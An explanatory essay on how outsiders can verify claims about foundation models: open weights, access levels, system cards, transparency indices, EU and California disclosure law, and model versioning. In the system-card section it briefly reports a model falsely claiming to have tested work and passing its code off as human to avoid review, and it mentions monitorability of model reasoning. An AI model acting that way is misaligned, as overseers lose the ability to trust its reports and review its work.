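# Open model weights, documentation and closed-model comparisons as ways of verifying foundation models

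## What is being checked, and by what kinds of evidence

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on foundation models. The companies that build these models make many claims about how the models score on tests of mathematics or programming, which requests they refuse, and what went into their training. Customers, regulators and researchers rely on these claims, usually without seeing any of the work behind them.

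Outsiders can check a foundation model in several ways. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, so a tester can run a private copy. Most developers also publish documents about their models. A tester can put the same questions to several models through the companies' online services and compare the answers. Occasionally, a company agrees to let an outside assessor see what the public can't. Whether a downloadable copy is better evidence than documents or online comparisons depends a good deal on what is being checked, although many people in industry and universities believe it is better.

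### Weights and training

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation done in many layers. Software splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into numbers. Each layer multiplies and adds those numbers and passes the result to the next, and the last layer produces a probability for every token that might follow. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The weights are the numbers the layers multiply by, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. The weights and the architecture, which is the plan of how the layers connect, together determine what the model computes. Whoever runs the model sets the decoding strategy, which is the rule for picking a token from the probabilities and is not part of the weights.

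Training sets the weights in two main stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model enormous quantities of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which does little except continue text. It may well respond to a question with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Post-training then changes the same weights further. The developer fine-tunes the model by training it on a smaller set of worked examples, and applies reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. The model learns to follow instructions and to refuse some of them.

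A researcher may use "pre-trained weights" to mean the base model, but a programmer who downloads a finished chat model will also call it pre-trained, since somebody else has already done the training. This ambiguity can mislead. If a company reports that its model refuses to help with weapons, the report applies to the finished weights, not to any base model the company published alongside them.

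Most people use a product rather than a model such as GPT-5 on its own. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat window, web access, and filters on inputs and outputs.

### Testing and verifying

Testing a model means running it to find out what it does. Verification means checking whether a claim is true without relying on the word of whoever made it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same distinction. It uses "evaluation" for measuring or characterising a system and "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as a figure for training compute, the amount of calculation that went into training.

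An assessor who wanted to confirm that figure would look for records of the chips and how long they ran, and might never run the model. Testing is the obvious way to verify other claims, but the results still need interpreting. Suppose a developer announces a score of 90 per cent on an examination and an outsider gets 84. The developer may have exaggerated, or the outsider may have used another version of the model, worded the questions differently or marked the answers more strictly. Until someone rules out these differences, the test doesn't show whether the developer's claim is true.

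Whether outsiders can check a model is a separate question from whether the model is good or safe. A model that is fully open to inspection can turn out to be dangerous, and another may behave well even though its developer gives nobody the means to confirm it.

### Five kinds of claim

Most of what developers say about their models falls under one of five heads.

1. Identity: this model is the one it is supposed to be. OpenAI's GPT-4o came in three dated versions, from May, August and November 2024, as Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, point out. "The answer came from GPT-4o" therefore leaves open which GPT-4o.
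2. Performance: the model does a task this well. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the claim that drew attention was that R1 roughly equalled OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks, the standard tests of the field.
3. Behaviour and safety: the model will, or will not, do certain things. OpenAI reported of gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, that even versions which its own staff had fine-tuned for harm did not reach its threshold for high capability.
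4. Origin: the model came from this data, or descends from that other model. Developers commonly publish a "knowledge cutoff", roughly the date of the latest material in the training data.
5. Process: the developer trained, tested and used the model in this way. The training-compute figure belongs here, and so does a statement that a safety team examined the model before staff began to use it.

These categories overlap. A benchmark score means little unless one knows which model produced it, so every performance claim includes an identity claim. The score also means less if the test questions were in the training data, a problem called contamination, which is a question of origin. Even a simple origin claim can need more detail. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that a single cutoff date may hide large differences in how recent a model's knowledge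 is from one task to another.

### What the checker can see

The usual terms for access come from software security. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adapted them to AI and added two new ones.

Each higher level of access to a model allows techniques that the lower levels rule out. With black-box access, a person can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities from which the system chose its words, or the activations, which are the intermediate numbers passed between layers. White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change in any weight or input would alter the result), and the freedom to fine-tune it. Casper and colleagues describe a level just short of this, which they call de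 facto white-box access, where an assessor can run any procedure on the model but cannot take a copy of the weights. A company could offer this without publishing anything.

Casper and colleagues also introduce the term outside-the-box access for information about how a model was made and is used: source code, training data, documentation, deployment details and the results of internal tests. It is independent of the other kinds of access. Someone who downloads a model has full white-box access but may know nothing about its training data, while a regulator could read every internal report without ever querying the model. Outside-the-box access also varies greatly in how much it reveals. A model card, the short public summary that often accompanies a release, counts, but Casper and colleagues rate it as much less informative than comprehensive records of training and testing.

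Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. They then ask what an auditor could learn from each ingredient of a model alone. Training data can show that some group of people hardly appears in it. The training procedure can show what the developer was aiming for. They give the example of Facebook, whose ranking algorithm around 2017 gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". Facebook's own data scientists later found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. But the same data or procedure can lead to many different models, depending on the developer's other choices, so an auditor needs the model itself to learn how it behaves. An auditor can't tell from the model alone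 what its developers intended or whether they took care.

From this, Cen and Alur conclude that black-box access is the minimum any auditor should have. It exposes no trade secrets, and one standard test can serve for systems that differ completely inside. Casper and colleagues call black-box access insufficient in their title, which is consistent with its being a minimum, and Cen and Alur themselves list things that a black-box audit will miss. The two teams disagree about how much more access auditors should ordinarily get.

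### From hosted services to fully open models

The public's access to a model depends on what the developer releases. Closed models are at one end of the range, since outsiders can use them only through the developer's product or a hosted service. The model runs on someone else's computers, and people send it requests, often through an API (a way for one program to call another). Most of this access is black-box, though some services also return a few probabilities or let customers fine-tune the model.

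An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, along with the code needed to run them. Michaelov and colleagues use a slightly stricter standard, which requires the complete weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to get the model's full list of probabilities for any input.

Labels for anything beyond that are used inconsistently, especially "open source", which covers very different things. On 29 May 2026, the G7 digital ministers approved a common vocabulary in Paris after three months of work with the Open Source Initiative (2026), an organisation that promotes open-source software. The ministers treat openness as a spectrum with four tiers, all of which include the weights and the code to run them, free of charge.

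| G7 tier | Licence | Training code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights Available AI | Restricts use, for example by purpose or country | Not required | Not required |
| Open Weights AI | Open source | Not required | Not required |
| Open Source AI | Open source | Included | Included, or a detailed description where sharing is legally or technically impossible |
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Open source | Included | Included in full |

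For a tester, the two upper rows differ mainly in what the licence forbids, and models in both are open-weight in the ordinary sense. The developer of a fully open model publishes everything in the bottom row plus intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from various points during training. *Who gets to understand AI*, an essay from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), argues that researchers need all of this to assess a developer's claims.

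People cannot always use what a developer publishes. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running even a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open-weight models at the time, required at least eight high-end graphics chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers. At the original precision, the chips cost about $300,000. Small models run on a personal computer, and researchers can rent machines or use publicly funded facilities for large ones, but far more people are allowed to download a large model than can test it at home.

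### The argument for open weights

The claim that open weights are the best means of checking has both scholarly and commercial advocates. Michaelov and colleagues give the fullest academic statement of its technical part. Their subject is scientific inference, meaning what a researcher may conclude from experiments on a model, and checking a company's claim is a narrower job, but much of the reasoning carries over. On the commercial side there is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter that Microsoft (2026) hosts on its website. Its signatories warn that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Set out in steps, the argument has four premises:

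1. Published weights fix the object that people are testing.
2. Anyone can rerun a comparison under the same conditions.
3. Weights permit tests that a model's replies alone do not.
4. Outsiders do run these tests, and the results hold for the model people use.

Therefore, open weights verify claims about models better than documentation and closed-model comparisons do.

The first premise rests on what Michaelov and colleagues call the versioning problem. A company can change a hosted model without renaming it, and does not always announce the change. Companies also retire old models, after which nobody can repeat the research done on them. A downloaded model file stays the same, and its owner can keep it for years, run it again and, if the licence allows, share it.

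The second premise addresses a different difficulty, which is that a chat product's reply depends on more than one model's weights. The product may also include a hidden system prompt (standing instructions that the company puts ahead of the user's question), filters, web search, an undisclosed decoding strategy, and sometimes additional models. If product A beats product B, an outsider cannot tell whether the model or the rest of the product made the difference. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem, and see no reliable way around it for closed models at present. Someone who has the weights of two models can run both without the additions, using the same prompts and decoding strategy, and publish the script so that others can repeat the test. Michaelov and colleagues add that chips and software versions can still affect the results, so a careful tester reports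 those too.

One of their examples illustrates the third premise. A camper who forgot her pillow fills an old sweater with something as a substitute. A person who understands sweaters knows that "leaves" would be an odd but workable filling and that "water" would not work. To test whether a language model has learned this, a researcher compares the probabilities it assigns to the two words. The model's reply is not enough, since its most probable word may be neither of them. Asking the model to state its probabilities does not help much either, because its answer is not guaranteed to match the probabilities it computes. Access to the weights provides these probabilities and much else.

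The fourth premise moves the argument from what people could do to what they do. According to the industry letter, open-weight models "allow a broad community of researchers and developers to examine their behavior", find weaknesses and build protections. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious, saying that an open and relatively decentralised ecosystem may help because more people can take part in finding and fixing flaws. The second half of the premise gets less attention. Outsiders test the file they downloaded, but the public may be using an altered copy, or a product with added filters and instructions.

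The conclusion depends on all four premises. If published files changed as quietly as hosted services do, two laboratories that disagreed about a model could never be sure they had tested the same thing. If nobody could rerun a comparison, readers would have to take an outsider's score on trust, much as they do the developer's own. Without the third premise, a company could match most of what open weights offer by keeping old versions online, with nothing wrapped around them, and promising not to change them. The case for downloading the weights would then rest only on doubt about that promise. Without the fourth, the files could be open to examination, but nothing would be verified because nobody would examine them.

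The word "better" also has no single meaning across the five kinds of claim. Michaelov and colleagues find that whether a closed model is suitable depends on the research question. A closed model works as well as an open one for showing that some system can do something at all. It would be suitable for comparing two models only if its provider first solved the versioning and credit assignment problems. Even open weights are only sometimes enough to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, and the researcher may need the training data or training code as well. The alternatives depend on the claim too. For a performance claim, the alternative to testing the weights is a comparison through hosted services. A process claim offers nothing to compare, so the choice is between the developer's own account, which Brundage and colleagues liken to companies "checking their own homework",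 and an assessor who has seen the records.

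## What model documentation can and cannot establish

Readers of model documentation rely on the developer's word, which is informative when the developer knows the facts and has reason to state them fully. Developers usually know more about a model than anyone else, but their incentive to be candid varies from one claim to the next. A high mathematics score helps sell a model, so the announcement of one is weak evidence on its own. An admission of a weakness is stronger evidence. For example, OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent its September 2026 report that the new GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which means roughly that someone reading the model's written reasoning was less likely to catch it misbehaving.

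### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the model card in 2019. It would be a page or two long, with nine headings covering such things as the model's intended use, training data, test data and known limits. They also wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, because a model that does well on average can still work badly for one group. One of their sample cards, for a program that detected smiles in photographs, gave error rates by age and sex.

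Several documents similar to model cards now exist, such as datasheets for datasets and "agent cards" for systems that act on a user's behalf. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that these documents give other people the information to reduce risk but do not reduce it directly.

The largest developers now publish system cards, which cover a model together with the filters and instructions around it. A recent example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of a model with the same weights. Fable 5 is for the public and has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and is available to a small number of vetted partners. The card is 319 pages long, according to the blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*.

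Most of those pages report tests. About 40 pages cover the most serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and a dozen cover hacking. Nearly 120 cover alignment, which here means whether the model behaves as its developer intends, and more than 50 cover its skills in fields such as programming, science and law. The UK AI Security Institute and other outside bodies ran some of the tests.

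The account of the training data and process takes up less than a page. Anthropic writes that it used a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (text that other models generated). It says it removed duplicates and filtered the result, and that its web crawler follows site owners' instructions not to crawl their sites. Nobody could work out from this which books or datasets went into the model. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on the release, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

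OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has similar proportions, with about one page on data and training and nearly 30 on monitorability. Both companies write least about data and training, the subjects on which outsiders most depend on them for information.

### What only the developer can say

Outsiders depend on the developer mainly to learn where the training data came from, how the model was trained, what the company's internal tests found, and what the model is for.

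Intended use is the easiest thing for documentation to establish, because the developer's statement settles it. Readers depend on documentation more for internal results. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* of GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation built from more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own use of Codex, its programming tool, so nobody outside OpenAI could have run the test. Astra drew about half as many warnings of more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Anthropic's card likewise describes incidents inside the company. In one, Mythos 5 told staff that it had tested a piece of work from end to end when it had not. In another, it tried to pass its code off as a human's to avoid a second review.

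Anyone who downloads a model can see its final weights, but not the abandoned runs, the staff's instructions to the people who rated its answers, or the reasons for stopping training. Researchers have some ways to check claims about training data from outside, though they usually start from what the developer has disclosed.

Other people can test a model's performance and behaviour if they have access to it, so a document merely asserts what a test could show. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) write in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that a system card may be authoritative on the test procedure a company says it followed, but is not independent evidence that one model is safer than another. Cen and Alur argue that an auditor needs the model itself to obtain such evidence.

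They also offer a comparison with cars. American manufacturers must publish the fuel economy of their vehicles, and they measure it themselves, but the Environmental Protection Agency can run its own checks. Buyers can put some trust in the sticker because a manufacturer that cheats may be caught. Most figures in a system card have no comparable agency to check them.

### How a true document can mislead

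A document can mislead readers even if every sentence in it is accurate. For example, its results may come from a different checkpoint than the one customers use. Anthropic saves "snapshots" of a model at various points in training, and writes that its results come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. Without that statement, a reader couldn't rule out that an accurate score came from a version customers don't use.

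Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights, but test results for one may not apply to the other. Mythos 5 is far better than the older Claude Opus 4.8 at turning software flaws into working attacks. Fable 5's filters detect cybersecurity requests and route them to Opus 4.8, so the public gets roughly the older model's performance on those tasks. Anthropic explains this and labels which version it tested, but mix-ups still happen. In April 2026, a day after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation from it that had come from Claude Opus 4.6.

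A score can also mislead when the document leaves out the test conditions. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI added that Fable's leaderboard result excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had been used. Without that note, the two scores would appear to cover the same tasks. The problem also applies more generally to Anthropic's June card, where figures for rival models mostly come from the rivals' own publications or from public leaderboards, so two columns of one table may rest on different procedures.

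Developers sometimes describe their own test conditions incorrectly. Sixteen days after publishing the June card, Anthropic corrected its account of a test called BenchCAD. The card had described a grading change that the company had not yet made when it produced the published scores, an error that an outsider with only the card could hardly have noticed.

The last cause is that companies choose which results to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that 12 of 13 companies published capability tests, while only four had tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Good scores attract customers, while reports of risk may lead to lawsuits. A company can also be selective within a single test by publishing only the average, which is still easier than publishing the results by group that Mitchell and colleagues asked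 for seven years ago.

### How much developers disclose

The Transparency Index has scored developers since 2023. For the latest edition, in 2025, Wan and colleagues asked 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's main model: 34 about what went into the model, 30 about the model itself and 36 about its use. The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports. The researchers then compiled reports on six more from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every answer independently and agreed 89 per cent of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores, which raised the average by nearly ten points.

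The final average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The drop probably overstates the decline in disclosure, because Wan and colleagues had rewritten the test, adding 55 new questions, making several others stricter and leaving only nine unchanged. Still, some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but none of them in 2025.

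The five developers of open-weight models averaged about 50, compared with about 35 for the eight developers of closed models. Much of that lead comes from IBM's score of 95, the highest in the Index's history. Without IBM, the open group averages about 39. Of the other four open developers, AI21 Labs scored 66, and the three best known, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30. Writer, which kept its weights closed, scored 72.

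The scores on particular topics are more revealing than the totals. These are percentages of the available points:

| Developer | Weights of main model | Basic facts about the model | How data was acquired | Properties of the data | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Alibaba | Open | 75 | 17 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | Open | 75 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| Meta | Open | 75 | 33 | 20 | 20 |
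| Anthropic | Closed | 25 | 25 | 0 | 60 |
| OpenAI | Closed | 0 | 8 | 0 | 60 |
| All 13 companies | | 38 | 31 | 15 | 32 |

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta document basic facts such as model size and architecture well, though anyone could learn much of this from the downloaded files. They disclose about as much about data as the closed developers do, and less about risks than Anthropic or OpenAI. They seem to have published weights in place of documents, at least on data and risks.

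The Index measures whether a company has disclosed something, not whether the disclosure is true. A company can earn a point by explaining that it lacks a piece of information and naming the supplier that has it. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

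Ratings also depend on the questions used to score developers. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), another scoring scheme, puts xAI among the better documented developers, whereas the Index gives it 14 out of 100, the joint lowest score. When the Atlas was applied to 100 model cards from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, more than 90 per cent covered architecture and test metrics, but only about a fifth covered how to interpret the model's workings.

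An older and much larger study of Hugging Face, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), found similar gaps. It examined all 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Fewer than half, 32,111, had a model card, though these models accounted for about 90 per cent of downloads. A keyword search found a section on training in about 74 per cent of the cards, on limitations in 17 per cent and on evaluation in 15 per cent. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39 per cent had a section on limitations and 47 per cent had one on evaluation.

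A keyword search can show that a section exists, but not that anyone put much thought into it. Of the 639 cards that mentioned environmental impact, 85 per cent had text that a model-building tool had apparently filled in automatically. In a separate experiment, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending 40 minutes on each. Downloads of those models rose moderately. A useful card takes encouragingly little time to write, but one written in 40 minutes is unlikely to contain much that its author had to investigate.

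Developers publish some model cards late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its card in August. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, checked the public cards of 14 widely used image and video generators. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had none, and only the cards for OpenAI's Sora models had sections on child safety. As the paper warns, a missing document doesn't prove that a model lacks safeguards.

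Corrections are harder to interpret. Anthropic's June changelog records a change in the summary's assessed alignment risk from "low" to "very low", to match the body of the card. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the assessment back to "low" after the company disclosed a number of incidents. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a change log. A public list of mistakes is a reason to trust an author somewhat more, but it also shows that the first version contained errors and that the author was the one in a position to find them.

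### AlphaFold 3: from paper to weights

AlphaFold 3, a scientific model, is an unusually clear example of what documentation can establish before a model's weights are released. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described it in *Nature* in May 2024. It predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins joined to other molecules, including ligands, the small molecules from which many drugs are made. On PoseBusters, a set of 428 protein–ligand structures, it placed the ligand correctly about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for Vina, an established docking program.

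The paper came with detailed pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps that a computer cannot run, but without the code or the weights. Scientists could use a free website, but it limited daily predictions and accepted only a short list of ligands, which ruled out most work on new drugs. More than a thousand people signed a letter of protest to *Nature*. One of its organisers, the structural biologist Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper and asked for the code without success. The journal replied in an editorial that it sometimes makes exceptions to its rules on code, and that much important research happens in private companies.

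DeepMind released the code in November 2024. Academics could request the weights for non-commercial use, on terms that forbade using the model's output to train a competing model. The weights are far from open, since DeepMind decides who receives them and prohibits commercial use.

Several tests followed. In a 2025 study, Peter Škrinjar and colleagues ran AlphaFold 3 and three similar models on 2,600 protein–ligand structures that had become public after AlphaFold 3's training data ended. All four did well when a structure resembled something in the training data and much worse when it didn't. The researchers concluded that the models had largely memorised how ligands fit. The website could not have handled so large a test with such varied ligands.

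Matthew Masters and colleagues took a protein that binds ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells, and altered the binding site on the computer so that ATP should no longer fit. AlphaFold 3 still placed ATP in the same spot, which suggests that the model was relying more on familiar patterns than on the physics of binding.

Both results show how much less the 76 per cent figure meant for an unfamiliar drug than a reader might have supposed, though neither shows that it was false. The *Nature* paper also states that the PoseBusters figure came from a separate model, trained on older data to make the test fair. The version that scientists later received was therefore slightly different from the one tested.

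Other groups used the published description of AlphaFold 3 to build similar models, including Boltz-1 at MIT and Protenix at ByteDance. Few system cards would make this possible. But a rebuilt model has its own weights, so its success shows that the method works without confirming what DeepMind reported about AlphaFold 3.

The website also allowed some checking before November. Fatima Hitawala and Jeffrey Gray used it to test how well the model docks antibodies, and reported in September 2024 that the model failed more than half the time when run from a single random starting point. DeepMind's paper stated that its own antibody results used 1,000 starting points, but the website's daily limit made it impractical for anyone else to repeat those results.

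### What the law requires on paper

The EU's AI Act has imposed documentation duties on developers of foundation models, which it calls general-purpose AI models, since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Developers have four basic duties, and open-source models escape two of them:

| Document | Who sees it | Most open-source models | Open-source models with "systemic risk" |
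|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | EU and national authorities, on request | Exempt | Required |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Those companies | Exempt | Required |
| Copyright policy | The developer need not publish it | Required | Required |
| Summary of training content | The public | Required | Required |

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, a threshold that covers the largest models. Developers of these models must also document how they tested them.

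A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides a form for meeting the first two duties. Signatories record the model's architecture and size, how they trained it, where the data came from and how they selected it, and how much computing and energy they used. The form marks which entries are for the authorities and which are for companies that build on the model. Little of the information is for the public, though the Code encourages signatories to consider publishing it. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes a wider trend in which voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly direct information to private recipients.

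Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta had not signed the Code when Wan and colleagues finished their work. The Act still applies to them, and they must show in some other way that they comply.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes a more public approach. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and has no exemption for open weights. Before or when releasing a model, its developer must publish a report covering such things as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part in them. They may redact trade secrets. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules and cases, reproduces the legislature's explanation that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

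### Is the open-source exemption justified?

The EU exemption applies only if the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or restrict companies with very many users. According to the Act's preamble, the exemption is justified because such a release already provides a high level of transparency.

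This reasoning holds for part of what the exempt documents contain. A regulator can count the parameters of a downloadable model, and a company that builds on the model can examine it directly. The reasoning fails for the rest, because weights do not disclose the training process, the choices behind it, how the data was selected or how much energy was used. The legislators evidently saw some of this, since they concede in the preamble that an open release may reveal little about training data, and they keep the summary and the copyright policy compulsory for that reason.

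Developers rarely fill the gap voluntarily. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The low scores for data at Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta are consistent with this finding.

A better defence of the exemption is that paperwork might discourage a university group or small company from giving away a model, since it earns nothing directly from doing so. The public also loses less than it may seem, because the technical documentation would have gone only to the authorities. These are fair reasons to go easy on small developers. But the exemption depends on the licence rather than the developer's size, so a very rich company can use it for any model below the systemic-risk threshold. A short compulsory form on training, compute and data selection would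 cost such a company almost nothing and would give information that the weights don't provide.

### Liability for false statements

Documentation has an advantage over weights because developers can be punished for lying in it. Under the AI Act, a developer that gives the Commission incorrect or misleading information in answer to a formal request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for the larger developers. Weights contain no statements that could be false, and under most open licences the software comes "as is", without any warranty.

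Legal liability for false statements makes documentation more credible, particularly on data and process, where readers have little other evidence. It works only if someone can discover the lie, and for that the authorities need records, a way to inspect the model or an employee who is willing to talk. Liability can also lead companies to disclose less. Wan and colleagues suggest that fear of it is one reason developers publish less about risks than about capabilities. Companies can also stay vague, because a paragraph about "public and private datasets" is very hard to prove false. California's rule exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Because the rule concerns catastrophic risk, an inflated mathematics score falls under ordinary advertising and securities law instead.

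## Knowing that two testers have the same model

When two laboratories report different scores for what they believe is the same model, they may have tested different models. The case for open weights starts from the premise that publishing the weights removes this doubt, because everyone can then test the same fixed file. This is mostly true, but identical weights can still produce different answers, and many testers of open-weight models don't run the file themselves. They send their questions to a company that says it is running that file.

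### What can change behind a name

Michaelov and colleagues describe a versioning problem in which a company changes or retires the model behind a name. This problem can affect even people who test on the same day. OpenAI sometimes gives ChatGPT updates to some users before others, and some chat products use past conversations to adapt to each customer. Two people who type the same question may therefore be testing slightly different systems.

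Dated versions help, but the company still decides how long each one stays online. Michaelov and colleagues say a full solution would require the company to let researchers choose an exact version, commit to keeping old versions available for a reasonable time, and give some assurance that it was doing both. They know of no company that does all three.

The credit assignment problem would remain even if a company froze its product, because the product contains more than a model. Language models react strongly to small changes in wording, so a hidden system prompt can alter a result. Anthropic is one of the few companies to publish any part of its prompts. Tools can affect results even more. A language model with a calculator does better at arithmetic than the same model without one.

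If the versions stayed fixed, researchers could still compare two closed products as wholes. That may be enough for a customer choosing between them, but not for someone who wants to check a claim about the model itself.

Laboratories that download a model's weights can confirm that they have the same version by checking that their files' checksums match. A checksum is a short string of characters that software computes from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. A developer can still replace or remove the file on the download page, so Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded a model, and to keep a copy if they can.

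### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known example of a hosted model changing comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks, including saying whether a number was prime. Confino (2023) reported in *Fortune* that GPT-4's accuracy on this task had fallen from 98 per cent to 2 per cent, and many readers took this to mean that the model had become much worse at mathematics.

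Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, found that the test was flawed because all 500 numbers were prime. The March version of GPT-4 scored almost full marks because it nearly always answered "prime", and the June version scored almost none because it nearly always answered "composite", though neither version was working out the answer. On 500 composite numbers, the decline disappeared, as TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) also reported. GPT-3.5's answers had shifted in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor judged all four versions equally bad at the task.

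They argued more broadly that capability differs from behaviour, because a model may be able to do something and still not do it in response to a particular prompt. Its capabilities come from pre-training, which companies seldom repeat, whereas fine-tuning can change how it responds. The prime-number results showed that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but gave no evidence that it had lost an ability.

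The models' behaviour had still changed, however, and this mattered to anyone whose software depended on the old answers. OpenAI conceded that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse" in a July 2023 note quoted in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Chen and colleagues recommended that users monitor these models continuously.

Narayanan and Kapoor could correct the record only because OpenAI still offered the March versions that summer. According to Michaelov and colleagues, both versions of GPT-3.5 in the study have since gone offline, so nobody can now repeat either experiment on them.

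### Which questions a closed model can answer

Michaelov and colleagues sort research by what it sets out to establish, and say for each goal which kind of model is sufficient:

| Research goal | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Produce solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model performs | Only if the provider solves versioning | Yes |
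| Compare models | Only if the provider solves versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's outputs | Only if the provider also releases more information, such as token probabilities | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's internal workings | No | Sometimes; may also need training data or code |

The first row covers existence proofs. If a chatbot translates a difficult poem well, then some system can do so, even if the company later changes the chatbot. The same goes for a mathematical proof or a computer program, which people can check without knowing anything about the model that wrote it. Michaelov and colleagues allow two further uses. A closed model's score can serve as a rough upper target for open models, and researchers who study how chatbots affect people should generally test the products people use.

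An existence proof is much more useful for refuting a safety claim than for confirming one. If a company says its model never explains how to make a nerve agent, one well-recorded reply that does so refutes the claim, even if the company changes the model the next day. A thousand refusals would not establish the claim, and they would be poor evidence of how next month's version would behave.

### Why identical weights give different answers

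Some variation between answers is deliberate, because the usual decoding strategies sample each token at random from the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the sampling favours likelier tokens. A temperature of zero means always picking the likeliest token, which is called greedy decoding. Even then, the same question often gets different answers, although in theory it should always get the same one.

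The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the example of a format that keeps three digits. Adding 23.4 to 1,230 gives 1,253.4, which the format stores as 1,250. Because additions lose digits in this way, their order can change the total. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracts 10<sup>20</sup> gets zero, but if it subtracts 10<sup>20</sup> from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. The company took eight numbers that should sum to zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

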